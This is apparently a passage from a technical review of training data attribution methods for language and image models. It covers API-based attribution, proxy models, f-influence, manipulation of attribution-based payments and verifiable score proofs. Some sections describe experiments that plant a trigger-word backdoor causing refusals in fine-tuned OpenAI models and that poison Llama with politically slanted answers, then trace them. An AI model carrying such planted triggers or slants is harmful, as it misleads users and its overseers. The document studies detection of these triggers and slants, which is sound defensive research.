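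The reported time for that selection fell from 10,843 seconds with LESS to 74 seconds with the network. But computing LESS gradients for 5% of the data should take about 540 seconds, so the 74 seconds probably exclude part of the teacher's computation. They also exclude running the text encoder, which the researchers assume a developer already does for other purposes. Even with the 540 seconds added, the network would take about 94% less time than LESS.

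*Influcoder* also learns from gradients, but it trains a full text encoder. Including setup, it becomes faster than LESS after 7,100 examples and faster than LoGRA after 25,000, even when those methods use a smaller proxy model to save time. In a search for toxic examples among 10,000 conversations, it took 126 seconds plus 247 for setup, while LESS took 4,801. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.646 against 0.659 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Its training targets leave out the inverse Hessian, so the encoder's estimates do too.

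### When the data or the model changes

If a new newspaper joins the royalty scheme, the company will probably train the chatbot on its articles. All the stored shifts would then describe the old model, so the company would have to repeat the simulation for every publisher, not just the new one.

An encoder can score new text immediately. Sun and colleagues contrast this with datamodels, which assign fixed numbers to each training example and need refitting when the collection grows. But an encoder's accuracy depends on how closely the new text resembles its training data. In one test, the top-ranked training example had the same safety label as the query 90.6% of the time with GTE-Small and 87.2% with AirRep. Sun and colleagues suggest that training made the encoder worse here because the conversations it learned from contained no harmful content.

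*Influcoder* reports a significant drop in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data and recommends LESS or LoGRA for arbitrary sources. Its developers have not tested whether they could refit it quickly. The influence network had about the same error on new examples, but these came from the same dataset as the old ones. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür leave other kinds of data to future work and expect that retraining such a small network would be enough.

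AirRep learned from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, yet it matched the best gradient methods on Qwen models with up to seven billion and beat LoGRA on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One encoder can therefore serve several models, which saves a lot of computation. But like BM25, it gives the same ranking whatever the model, so it can't explain why an answer changed after an update. To check whether the ranking still holds after an update, the company could fine-tune the new model on a few dozen subsets and compare the encoder's predictions with the measured losses.

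## What can be done when a model is reachable only through an API?

Almost all the methods described so far need the model's weights. Outsiders often have only an API, an interface that takes inputs and returns the model's outputs, though some providers also offer fine-tuning. An investigator can fine-tune several copies and compare their losses, or train a proxy model and study that instead.

### Levels of access

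*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) sorts these situations into six levels by what the developer discloses. It distinguishes a model's architecture, meaning its general design (such as a ResNet or a Transformer), from the settings that complete it, such as the number of layers. The table lists the six levels and the forward-pass methods that can run at each, and adds a row for fine-tuning services, which the paper's list leaves out.

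| Level of access | What the investigator has | Forward-pass methods that can run |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Weights, architecture, settings and outputs | Forward-INF, Wang and colleagues' unlearning, UnTrac, UnTrac-Inv, the two-way updates of Berdoz and colleagues, Ma and Nyarko's stored shifts, For-Value |
| Fine-tuning service (added) | Outputs, and the ability to fine-tune hosted copies | DAUNCE |
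| Known architecture, with queries | General design and outputs | DAUNCE with prompts in place of fine-tuning |
| Known architecture only | General design | None on the model itself |
| Queries only | Outputs | DAUNCE with prompts in place of fine-tuning |
| No access | Nothing | AirRep, Influcoder and Wang and colleagues' image lookup, once someone has built them |
| Limited computation | Architecture and settings, but no trained model | The full-access methods, on an untrained or pretrained model |

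For-Value is in the top row because it needs hidden vectors, which public APIs rarely return. The encoders near the bottom need no access to the model because they never run it.

At every level, the investigator needs the training data, or at least the examples to be scored. Zhang and colleagues note that without them, the usual task is instead membership inference, which means determining whether a given example was in the training set.

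### Scoring by shared ups and downs

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, propose a method that can work through a fine-tuning service. The name stands for data attribution through uncertainty estimation. The method makes many slightly different copies of a model and looks for training examples whose losses rise and fall with the query's:

1. Start from the trained model and choose the number of copies, K.
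2. For each copy, draw a random subset of the training data and train the model a little further on it, with a small random disturbance.
3. Record the loss on the query and on every training example under each copy.
4. For each training example z, compute the covariance between its losses and the query's:

score of z for q = Σₖ (Lₖ(z) − average loss on z) × (Lₖ(q) − average loss on q) / (K − 1)

Lₖ is the loss under copy k. The covariance is positive if the two losses tend to be above average in the same copies, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Here are invented losses for four copies:

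| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Covariance with the query | Correlation with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | – | – |
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.033 | +1.00 |
| B | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +0.133 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.033 | −1.00 |

A's loss follows the query's exactly, so whatever helps the model with one helps it with the other. C's loss moves in the opposite direction, which indicates a conflict. B's loss follows the query's only loosely, but B has the highest covariance because its loss varies widely.

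Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranks A first. Pan and colleagues use the correlation in their experiments and show that this division has the same effect as dividing gradients by their length, the correction needed to keep unusual examples from dominating in TracIn.

DAUNCE resembles datamodels, which also train many models on random subsets of the data. Datamodels record only whether z was in each subset, while DAUNCE measures the loss on z, which also depends on similar examples. This may be why DAUNCE needs tens or hundreds of copies instead of thousands.

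### Why the covariance approximates an influence function

Let δₖ be the difference between the parameters of copy k and those of the original model. If it is small, the loss on z changes by about ∇L(z) · δₖ and the loss on the query by about ∇L(q) · δₖ. Across all the copies, the covariance of the two losses is therefore:

∇L(z)ᵀ C ∇L(q)

C, the covariance matrix of the parameter differences, describes how much each parameter varies from copy to copy and which parameters vary together. The formula matches an influence function if C is proportional to H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian.

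The random disturbance brings this about. At the start of training, Pan and colleagues multiply each example's gradient by a random number between −1 and 1, so every copy moves towards some examples and away from others. The average of these random pushes has a covariance proportional to F/n, where n is the number of training examples and F is the Fisher information matrix, which Wang and colleagues used in unlearning. Training the copy to its new minimum multiplies the push by H⁻¹. The covariance of the resulting moves is then proportional to:

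H⁻¹ (F/n) H⁻¹ ≈ H⁻¹/n

The last step holds because F is close to H in a well-fitted model. The more tightly the training examples constrain a parameter, the less it varies across copies. If one parameter has four times the curvature of another, its variance across copies is a quarter as large. We can therefore estimate the inverse Hessian from the variation across copies instead of computing it directly.

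The score has the opposite sign to the influence defined at the start, so a positive score means z helps with the query. The proof uses a variance of 1 for the random multipliers, but numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 have a variance of one third. This slip scales every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

### The version for APIs

Pan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box access. Under strict black-box access, the investigator can only send inputs and read outputs such as losses or token probabilities. API-based black-box access also lets the investigator fine-tune the model through the provider's service. The investigator cannot see the weights, gradients or architecture in either case.

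Someone without gradients can't multiply them by random numbers, so the API version drops the disturbance. Each copy minimises the ordinary training loss on its own subset Dₖ:

(1/|Dₖ|) × (sum of the losses on the examples in Dₖ)

This is plain fine-tuning, which a customer can order by uploading a file. The provider's computers still run backward passes, but the investigator sees only the losses. Pan and colleagues justify the change by measuring the gradients during training and finding that the disturbance contributed little to them compared with the ordinary loss.

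The proof covers the disturbance but not the random subsets that the API version uses instead. It extends easily to subsets, because the covariance of a random subset's average gradient is also proportional to F, and the same algebra then gives a multiple of H⁻¹. But this requires each copy to reach its new minimum, which a short fine-tuning run may not do.

Stopping early can even reverse the correction for curvature. Suppose one parameter has a curvature of 1 and another has a curvature of 10. After very little training, each copy has just moved along its subset's average gradient. That gradient varies more where the curvature is high, so the second parameter's variance across copies is about ten times the first's. By the end of training, it is a tenth of the first's. An outsider has no easy way to tell how long the fine-tuning runs need to be.

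When the API doesn't allow fine-tuning, Pan and colleagues give every copy of the model the same weights but a different prompt. For each copy, a search algorithm called BDPL looks for 50 tokens that lower the loss on that copy's subset when placed before the input. The argument about parameter differences doesn't apply because the parameters never change, so only experiments can show whether these scores estimate influence.

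### Results on CIFAR-10

Pan and colleagues measured the LDS for a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10. DAUNCE used 200 copies of the model, each trained for one pass over a random 30% of the data. With full access, it beat TRAK and LoGRA and roughly matched EK-FAC. The API version scored only slightly lower than the full-access version.

These results are good in relative terms, but the absolute scores are low. In a comparison of scoring rules, the LDS was 0.130 with correlation and 0.124 with covariance. Pan and colleagues also varied the number of copies and fitted a curve to the results, which levels off at an LDS of 0.16. According to the curve, the LDS is 0.09 with ten copies and already close to that limit with 50, so more copies would add little.

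The comparison also favours DAUNCE because Pan and colleagues ran TRAK on a single model, although its designers average over several. The 200 copies together took as much training as 60 passes through the data, which would have been enough to train at least a few more models for TRAK.

The researchers tested the full-access version of DAUNCE on language models by removing training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, removed between 500 and 3,000 of the problems each method scored highest, fine-tuned it again, and counted how many test questions it no longer got right. Removing the problems DAUNCE chose caused more of these new errors than removing those LoGRA chose. In a similar test on following instructions, DAUNCE was slightly behind when they removed 5,000 of the 20,000 examples and clearly ahead when they removed more. These tests give direct evidence about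 the influence of groups of examples, but they used models whose weights the researchers had.

### Tests on OpenAI's models

Pan and colleagues then applied DAUNCE to GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. To their knowledge, this was the first data attribution on proprietary language models. They took 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. In 500 of them, they inserted the word "BlackMagic" at a random place and replaced the answer with a fixed refusal. Fine-tuning on all 5,000 through OpenAI's service taught each model to refuse whenever the word appeared.

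To trace the refusals, they trained 50 copies of each fine-tuned model, each on 512 random training examples. At a batch size of 32, that is 16 training steps per copy. Scoring the training set then takes 250,000 queries, one per example per copy. The resulting losses can be reused, so tracing another output takes only 50 more queries.

For randomly chosen queries that triggered a refusal, the top-ranked training examples consistently included altered ones. On two of the models, the top examples also used the trigger word in the same grammatical position as the query, for instance between a subject and a verb. For queries without the trigger, the top-ranked examples were questions on similar topics.

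The results for OpenAI's models are examples, with no success rate and no retraining. The task is also easy, because a text search for "BlackMagic" would find all 500 altered questions, and any of them counts as a right answer. All 500 have the same refusal as their answer, so a copy trained on more of them will do better on the whole group, and their losses will move together. The test shows that the method can detect a strong signal through an API, but not that it can identify which of the 500 examples mattered most.

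The test also doesn't trace behaviour to the data OpenAI used to build its models. Pan and colleagues attributed a behaviour to 5,000 examples they had uploaded themselves. This would help a company that fine-tuned a hosted model on its customer-service records and wants to know which records led to a rude reply, but not a novelist who suspects that a chatbot was pretrained on her books. She could measure the losses on her chapters under copies fine-tuned on other text, but the covariances would reflect differences between the copies, which come from the fine-tuning data.

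### Can anyone still do this?

DAUNCE needs a fine-tuning service and access to probabilities, and OpenAI is withdrawing the service. OpenAI says that on May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only three GPT-4.1 models as eligible for the kind of fine-tuning that DAUNCE uses.

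OpenAI is also retiring the models used in the experiments. According to its *Deprecations* page, it plans to shut down GPT-4.1 nano on October 23, 2026, and the other two models on January 14, 2027, along with all their fine-tuned versions. New customers can't repeat the experiment, and existing customers have little time left to do so. The version that uses prompts has the same problem, because it also started from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on known data.

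Probabilities are still available for some models. OpenAI offers an option to return the log-probability of each token in a reply, but its *Create chat completion* says support for such options varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that the option works on some GPT-5-series models and fails on others.

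Even where the option works, it covers the tokens the model itself wrote, but DAUNCE needs the loss on the training example's answer, which may be different. For a multiple-choice question, an investigator can request the most likely alternatives to the first token and look up the probability of the right letter. A long answer that the model would not have written is much harder to score this way.

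The method could run on any service, not just OpenAI's, that accepts fine-tuning data and returns probabilities for a chosen text.

### Studying a proxy instead

An investigator who can't fine-tune the target can train a proxy model on the same data, run an attribution method on the proxy, and hope the scores also apply to the target. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing TRAK scores on various proxies and measuring how well they predicted the target's behaviour after retraining on 50 random subsets.

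The experiments used three target models: ResNet-9 trained to tell cats from dogs, a Music Transformer trained on piano pieces, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They also tested distillation, which trains the proxy to match both the training data and the target's output probabilities. This requires queries to the target but not access to its weights.

| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS without distillation | LDS with distillation |
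|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same architecture and size | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| ResNet-9 | Wider layers | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| ResNet-9 | Narrower layers | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| ResNet-9 | More blocks per stage | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-9 | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
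| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 | Same | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

Design mattered more than size. TinyResNet kept about two thirds of the LDS with 1/66 of the parameters, while ResNet-18, which is more than twice the size of the target, kept less than a third.

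The results of Zhang and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that an investigator who knows the architecture family can guess the remaining settings without losing much accuracy. ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as ResNet-9, yet it did worse than a plain convolutional network. Extra layers also hurt the Music Transformer and, to a smaller degree, ResNet-9, whereas extra width did no harm. An investigator who knows only that a model is a Transformer could easily guess the wrong depth.

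### Why copying the outputs barely helps

Distillation changed the LDS by at most 0.03, and in about half of the cases the LDS stayed the same or fell. The distillation had worked, since the distilled proxies' outputs were closer to the target's than the ordinary proxies' outputs were.

Queries show a model's current predictions, but influence depends on how training would change them. Two models can give the same answers and still learn differently. Suppose one model uses a single parameter to recognise both a cat photograph and a dog photograph, and another uses a separate parameter for each. Both may assign exactly the same probabilities to the two photographs. A training step on the cat changes the prediction for the dog only in the first model, so the influence of one photograph on the other differs between the models.

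Investigators who can only query a commercial model can train a proxy to imitate any number of its outputs without bringing the proxy's attribution scores any closer to the commercial model's. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that current methods still fail for fully black-box models. Pan and colleagues succeeded with strict access, but they knew the fine-tuning data and had planted the behaviour they were looking for.

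### Small proxies for large models

A developer who knows the architecture can use proxies with more confidence. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, studied how small a proxy can be before its response to the training data stops resembling the large model's.

Researchers trained language models of several sizes on ten different training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by data-selection methods. They then compared how the choice of training set changed the losses of small and large models on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters changed in much the same way as those of models with 760 million, although training the smaller models took 1/175 as much computation.

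The agreement held even on tests where the small models did no better than guessing. Accuracy can stay at chance while the loss changes, because a small shift in the probability of the right answer affects the loss even when it is too small to change the model's choice.

The smallest proxies, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less computation, were less reliable. They agreed well with the large model on four of the test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. Agreement on individual questions was high for most of HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, and lower for SQuAD. A proxy that works for one kind of query may therefore give misleading results for another.

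The ten training sets differ from one another by far more than one document, so these results don't show that a proxy can rank documents. Khaddaj and colleagues provide better evidence from image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores on ResNets of various widths and tested the scores against the widest ResNet. On ImageNet, using proxies 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the scores' accuracy fell sharply only when the proxies were even smaller.

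This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who also found that width matters little. It doesn't show what happens when the depth is wrong. Because an LDS of 0.21 is already low, Khaddaj and colleagues caution that better attribution methods might lose more when run on small proxies.

Choosing training data was more sensitive to proxy size. They selected pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model using proxies of different sizes. Every proxy's selection clearly beat a random one, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy's training computation fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

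### Scores from a model that has learned nothing

Zhang and colleagues also computed scores on models with random weights. TRAK's LDS was clearly above zero for small digit classifiers and for ResNet-9, and it improved when they averaged over more random models. They could also use the scores to find mislabelled images more often than chance. Influence functions and TracIn did somewhat worse, and representer points (Yeh and colleagues) did little better than guessing.

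The gradients of a randomly initialized network depend on the input, the label and the architecture, so some of what determines influence is fixed before training. For example, two similar photographs with the same label tend to push the network's parameters in similar directions, and they often still do after training.

Zhang and colleagues compared TRAK scores from the public pretrained GPT-2 with scores from a version fine-tuned on the Wikipedia text. The LDS was 0.182 for the pretrained model and 0.161 for the fine-tuned one, though the difference may not mean much, because the fine-tuned model scored 0.169 in the proxy experiment. The pretrained model's scores were at least as good even though it had never trained on the examples being ranked. When GPT-2 was fine-tuned on the 60% of examples with the highest scores, the two rankings led to similar losses, both lower than with a random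 choice of examples.

Saturation could explain why fine-tuning didn't improve the scores, since gradients shrink on examples that a model has already learned. For-Value also performed well on pretrained models, perhaps for the same reason.

Skipping the fine-tuning saves computation for a developer who wants to filter data. It also helps someone investigating a commercial model that was fine-tuned from a public one, because they can compute the scores on the public model. The investigator must know which public model was used and have the fine-tuning data.

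### A training recipe or a particular model?

A model can be used to explain the effect of data it was never trained on, partly because of what the LDS measures. The test retrains the target on random subsets, so each result comes from a new model with its own random starting point. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a high LDS shows that the scores predict how a training recipe (the architecture and training procedure) responds to data, but not that they explain one particular model made with that recipe.

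Suppose a training recipe produces a classifier that mistakes the deer for a horse in three runs out of ten, and removing the mislabelled photograph lowers this to one in ten. The photograph makes the error more likely, so ranking it highly is correct. But a customer who got a wrong answer used one finished model, which might have made the mistake even if it had been trained without that photograph.

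Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that, because the same data can produce different models, attribution should predict how the data changes the whole distribution of possible outputs. This is a sensible goal for a developer deciding what to train on next, but someone investigating a deployed system needs an answer about that particular system.

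Proxies are well suited to studying a training recipe but poorly suited to studying a particular model, because they share none of the random choices made in its training. DAUNCE should do better on a particular model because every copy starts from the model under study, although its published LDS results don't test this. The further-training procedure of Wei and colleagues would be a better test. An investigator could use a fine-tuning service to train the hosted model a little more with and without a high-scoring group of examples, repeat this with several random orders, and compare the losses on the query. Pan and colleagues report no such test on OpenAI's models, and few people can now run one there because of the closure of the fine-tuning service.

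## Can an auditor rely on the scores?

Auditors use influence scores to make decisions such as which training examples to delete or whom to pay. Some of these decisions need only a correct ranking, but others need calibrated scores, where a score of 0.4 means a real change of 0.4 in the loss.

| Audit question | What an error could cost | What the scores must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples poisoned the model? | The harmful behaviour survives, or the developer deletes good data | A ranking |
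| Did test data leak into training? | Buyers trust an inflated test result, or an honest developer faces a false accusation | A ranking, and a threshold for deciding that nothing leaked |
| Whose work shaped an output? | The wrong people get the money | Calibrated sizes |
| What caused an unwanted behaviour? | The developer retrains at great expense and the behaviour remains | A ranking to find suspects, then the size of their combined effect |

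An auditor looking for poisoned data can read the first few hundred examples in the ranking and ignore the false alarms. Missing a poisoned example is more serious, so the auditor needs to know how far down the ranking to read.

Forward-INF was good at finding leaked copies, but every query in that test had a copy to find. Some training example ranks first even when nothing leaked, so the auditor also needs to know how high the top score usually is for a test question that was never in the training data.

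Payments depend on the sizes of the scores. If a company divides a fixed pool of money among publishers in proportion to their scores, doubling every score doesn't change the payments, but a publisher with twice the influence of another must still get twice the score. Forward-INF's scores rise and fall with the step size, and nobody has shown that the ratios between them are accurate.

The developer needs to know whether removing the top-ranked examples would fix an unwanted behaviour. Those examples may account for only a small part of the behaviour, or the model may also learn it from other examples. Retraining without all of the top-ranked examples is the most direct check.

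### Scores that change with the random seed

Nguyen and colleagues found that the influence of one image on another was usually indistinguishable from training noise. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show that even a small change in training can alter a score. They trained a small network on MNIST digits twice, swapping only the positions of two images of the same digit in the training order. One of these images had a high influence when the network saw it early and a much lower one when it came later.

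Averaging over several training runs helps, but an average can hide a difference that matters. In an example from Panda and colleagues, deleting either of two training examples raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average. Deleting the first produces that gain in every run, while deleting the second raises accuracy by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. A developer who will retrain only once should delete the first, but one who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second.

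Panda and colleagues therefore define influence through a statistical test and call it f-influence. Suppose a developer trains many models with a set of examples S and many without it, using different seeds, and records each model's loss on the query. Someone then sees one of these losses and has to guess whether that model's training data included S. The easier the guess, the more influential S is.

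The guesser can wrongly decide that S was missing or wrongly decide that it was present. Reducing the rate of one error raises the rate of the other. The f-influence of S is the curve that gives the lowest possible rate of the second error for each rate of the first.

A whole curve for every example would be awkward to use. Training consists of many small, similar steps, and Panda and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions the curve approaches a standard shape, for much the same reason that sums of many random numbers approach a bell curve. A single number, μ, then describes it:

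μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

α and β are the rates of the two errors, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. μ is the distance between the centres of two bell curves, one for models trained with S and one for models trained without it, measured in standard deviations. Its sign gives the direction of the influence. If the guesser wrongly decides that S was missing 5% of the time, the other error rate is 95% when μ is 0, 74% when μ is 1 and 9% when μ is 3.

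In the deer example, removing the mislabelled photograph changed the loss by 1.9. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.9, μ has a size of 1, and a single retraining could easily fail to show the effect. If the standard deviation is 0.5, μ has a size of 3.8 and the effect is hard to miss. But a change of 0.019 with a standard deviation of 0.019 also gives a μ of size 1. μ therefore measures how reliably an influence stands out from the noise, not how large the influence is, so it is better suited to finding suspect training examples than to dividing royalties.

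### The link to privacy, and an estimate from one run

Privacy researchers use the same test for membership inference, which means guessing whether a record was in the training data. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting records, limits how accurate that guess can be, and one version of it uses the same curve of error rates. Privacy guarantees must hold for the worst possible dataset, whereas f-influence is measured for a given set of examples in a given dataset. F-influence can also be negative, unlike a privacy measure.

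Panda and colleagues suggest that this link could help with limited-access models, because some membership inference attacks need only an API. They leave this to future work.

Measuring f-influence directly would take hundreds of training runs for each set S. Their algorithm, f-INE, borrows a shortcut from privacy auditing and uses differences within one run in place of differences between runs:

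1. Train the model on all the data, and pause at regular intervals.
2. At each pause, compute the average gradient product between the query and a random batch that includes S. Do the same for a random batch without S.
3. Train a second, auxiliary model at the same time, and subtract its gradient products to remove trends that both models share.
4. Collect the results from all the pauses into two groups, with S and without S. Try every threshold for telling the groups apart, compute μ at each one, and keep the value furthest from zero.

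The "single training run" therefore involves training two models. Both train on S throughout, so the algorithm has no data from a model trained without S. Keeping the most extreme value of μ also tends to exaggerate weak influences, because some threshold will usually separate two small groups of numbers by chance.

To test f-INE on poisoned data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on LIMA, a set of instructions and answers, to which they added 50 answers with a negative slant on either Joe Biden or abortion. They used ten multiple-choice questions per topic as queries. The poisoned models gave more negative answers than a model trained on clean data, by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion.

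For Biden, the top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the poisoned examples, compared with 44% for LESS, the gradient method used earlier to choose fine-tuning data. The top fifth of a random ranking would contain about 20%. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less over three training runs, on the measure Panda and colleagues used.

One of the poisoned examples was a faintly cynical short story about Biden's childhood. LESS averages the gradient products over training, which gave the story a score close to zero. The products were unusual at a few checkpoints, and f-INE ranked the story in the top tenth.

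These results are an improvement, but an auditor who read the top fifth of the list would still miss more than a third of the planted examples. The experiment counted how many of them f-INE found, but did not test whether deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining the model would remove the slant.

F-INE computes gradients throughout training, so it is not a forward-pass method, and an auditor with only the finished model can't run it. But its definition of influence uses only losses, so an auditor who can fine-tune many copies on random subsets, as DAUNCE does, could compare the losses of copies trained on a suspect group with those of copies trained without it. This would work better for a few large groups than for thousands of individual examples.

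### Contributors who inflate their own scores

A contributor who is paid by influence has a motive to inflate the scores of their own data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a scenario in which a company regularly updates its model and pays for training data. For each test example in a set, the company pays a fixed amount for the 100 most influential training examples. One contributor makes small changes to real images or texts before submitting them.

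The researchers tried two kinds of attack. In one, the contributor has data similar to the company's, trains substitute models on it, and adjusts the images to have more influence on those models. In the other, the contributor only queries the company's existing model and looks for changes to the images that make it less confident of the correct answer. The altered examples behave like outliers, which tend to get high scores.

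The table gives the contributor's share of all payments. The contributor supplied about 1% of the images, or 0.3% of the text.

| Model, data and attribution method | Unaltered | Random changes | Attack with similar data | Attack with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST, influence functions | 0.98% | 0.97% | 4.77% | 6.31% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST, TRAK | 1.12% | 1.17% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
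| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, TRAK | 0.95% | 1.25% | 2.13% | 1.76% |
| Small language model, Shakespeare, TRAK | 0.35% | – | – | 0.92% |

The abstract reports inflation of 185% to 643% from the query attack. These figures are the new share as a percentage of the old one, so payments rose to between 1.85 and 6.4 times their original level. On CIFAR-10, random changes alone raised the share by about a third, so the attack's careful design explains only part of the increase there.

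Wang, Deng and colleagues did not test any forward-pass method. Forward-INF is probably vulnerable, because it tends to give higher scores to examples with long gradients and, unlike TracIn, does not compute gradient lengths that could be used to correct for this. DAUNCE's use of correlation should weaken an attack that relies on outliers, but not one that also changes the direction of the gradients.

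Later studies suggest that the problem extends beyond one payment scheme. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) finds that sellers in a data market can manipulate valuations that are based on how much a model memorises each example, even if they change only their own data, do not cooperate with each other and do not know the exact valuation algorithm. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) shows that participants who train a model jointly can distort its attribution scores without making the model worse overall, so a company that watches only its model's accuracy would not notice.

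### What defences can guarantee

One defence is to work out how far a score could move if the training data changed slightly. Li, Li and Chen (2025) do this for TRAK in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*. They certify a pair of training examples if no change to the data within a chosen limit could swap their order.

With the usual measure of distance, no pairs could be certified for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. TRAK, like an influence function, gives extra weight to directions in which the training data varies little, so a small change in one of those directions can change a score a lot. In this network, the weighting made the worst-case sensitivity over 10,000 times larger.

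They solve this by measuring changes relative to how much the data normally varies in each direction. If the training data has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.1 counts as 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. With this measure, they certified 68.7% of pairs.

Part of the improvement comes from redefining what counts as a small change. A shift of 0.1 in the second direction used to fall within the limit of 0.5, but it now falls outside and the guarantee no longer covers it. An attacker can choose such a shift, and a change too small to see in an image can still be large by this measure. The certificates are therefore better evidence of stability under ordinary variation in the data than of safety against a determined attacker.

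The same analysis shows that an example's self-influence, roughly how unusual it is compared with the rest of the data, limits how unstable its scores can be, so high self-influence can serve as a warning sign. When Li, Li and Chen ranked training examples by self-influence, the top 20% included 94.1% of those with corrupted labels. A company could withhold payment for examples with high self-influence until someone has inspected them. However, the attacks on payments leave the labels correct, so they may be harder to detect. The check would also delay payment for unusual original work.

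### Developers who report false scores

The developer has a motive to cheat too. Suppose a company pays each contributor a fixed rate per unit of influence. It could halve its bill by halving every score before publishing the list, and the ranking and the LDS would stay the same. The contributors can't easily recompute the scores because they lack the computing power.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) proposes a way for someone with much less computing power than the company to check the scores. The paper calls the company the prover and the person checking the verifier.

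An auditor can check the scores by drawing random subsets of the training data, training a model on each, and comparing its output with the output that the scores predict. The average squared difference is the prediction error. The number of models needed depends on the precision required, not on the size of the training set. But the auditor can't detect cheating from the error alone, because even the best possible scores have some error. The predictions add up the separate effects of training examples, but examples also interact, as duplicates do.

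Suppose the separate effects of the examples account for 0.3 of the variation in the model's output and interactions account for 0.1. The best possible scores then have an error of 0.1. Halving those scores leaves half of each separate effect unexplained. The error is squared, so it rises by a quarter of 0.3, from 0.1 to 0.175. To judge the scores, a verifier who measures 0.175 needs to know that 0.1 was achievable.

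The verifier can estimate the lowest achievable error without finding the best scores, by comparing models trained on overlapping subsets. If each training example affected the output independently of the others, the average product of two models' outputs would rise in a straight line as their subsets overlapped more. Interactions between examples make it curve upwards. The verifier estimates the straight line from pairs with little overlap and extends it to identical subsets. The lowest achievable error is the gap between this line and the actual average product for identical subsets.

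This estimate needs many models, so the protocol makes the prover train most of them:

1. The verifier picks random subsets of the training data and a random seed for each, sends them to the prover, and secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The prover trains a model on every subset with the given seed, and returns all the models along with the attribution scores.
3. The verifier retrains the marked models and rejects everything if any of them differs from the prover's version.
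4. The verifier uses the prover's models to estimate the lowest achievable error, trains some new models to measure the error of the submitted scores, and accepts the scores if the two errors are close enough.

With a tolerance of ε, the prover trains on the order of 1/ε³ models and the verifier on the order of 1/ε². Ignoring constant factors, a tolerance of 0.1 means that the prover trains about 1,000 models, and the verifier rechecks 100 of them and trains 100 new ones. If the prover falsified 50 of the 1,000, 100 random checks would have about a 0.6% chance of missing them all. A prover who falsifies only a few may escape the checks, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that a few false models barely affect the estimate.

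The protocol guarantees that an honest prover with near-optimal scores will very probably pass. It also guarantees that the auditor will very probably reject scores whose error exceeds the optimum by more than ε, even if they come from a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

### How much cheating the tolerance allows

The protection depends heavily on the tolerance ε. In the example above, halving the scores adds 0.075 to the error, so the halved scores would pass with a tolerance of 0.1. Catching them reliably requires a smaller tolerance, such as 0.05, and the verifier then needs about four times as many models.

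Small contributors get less protection because the guarantee covers the total error. All of one publisher's scores can be set to zero while the list as a whole remains close to optimal. Suppose a million documents have equal effects, and the company sets the scores of one publisher's 10,000 documents to zero. This adds 1% of 0.3, or 0.003, to the error. The verifier would have to train over 100,000 models to detect it.

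A larger training set doesn't require more models, but each model takes longer to train. A university could train 200 small image classifiers or fine-tune a language model 200 times, but it could not train a large language model from scratch 200 times.

The protocol also assumes that training twice with the same data and seed gives the same model. Graphics processors often produce slightly different results from run to run, so Karchmer and colleagues suggest accepting models whose outputs or losses are close.

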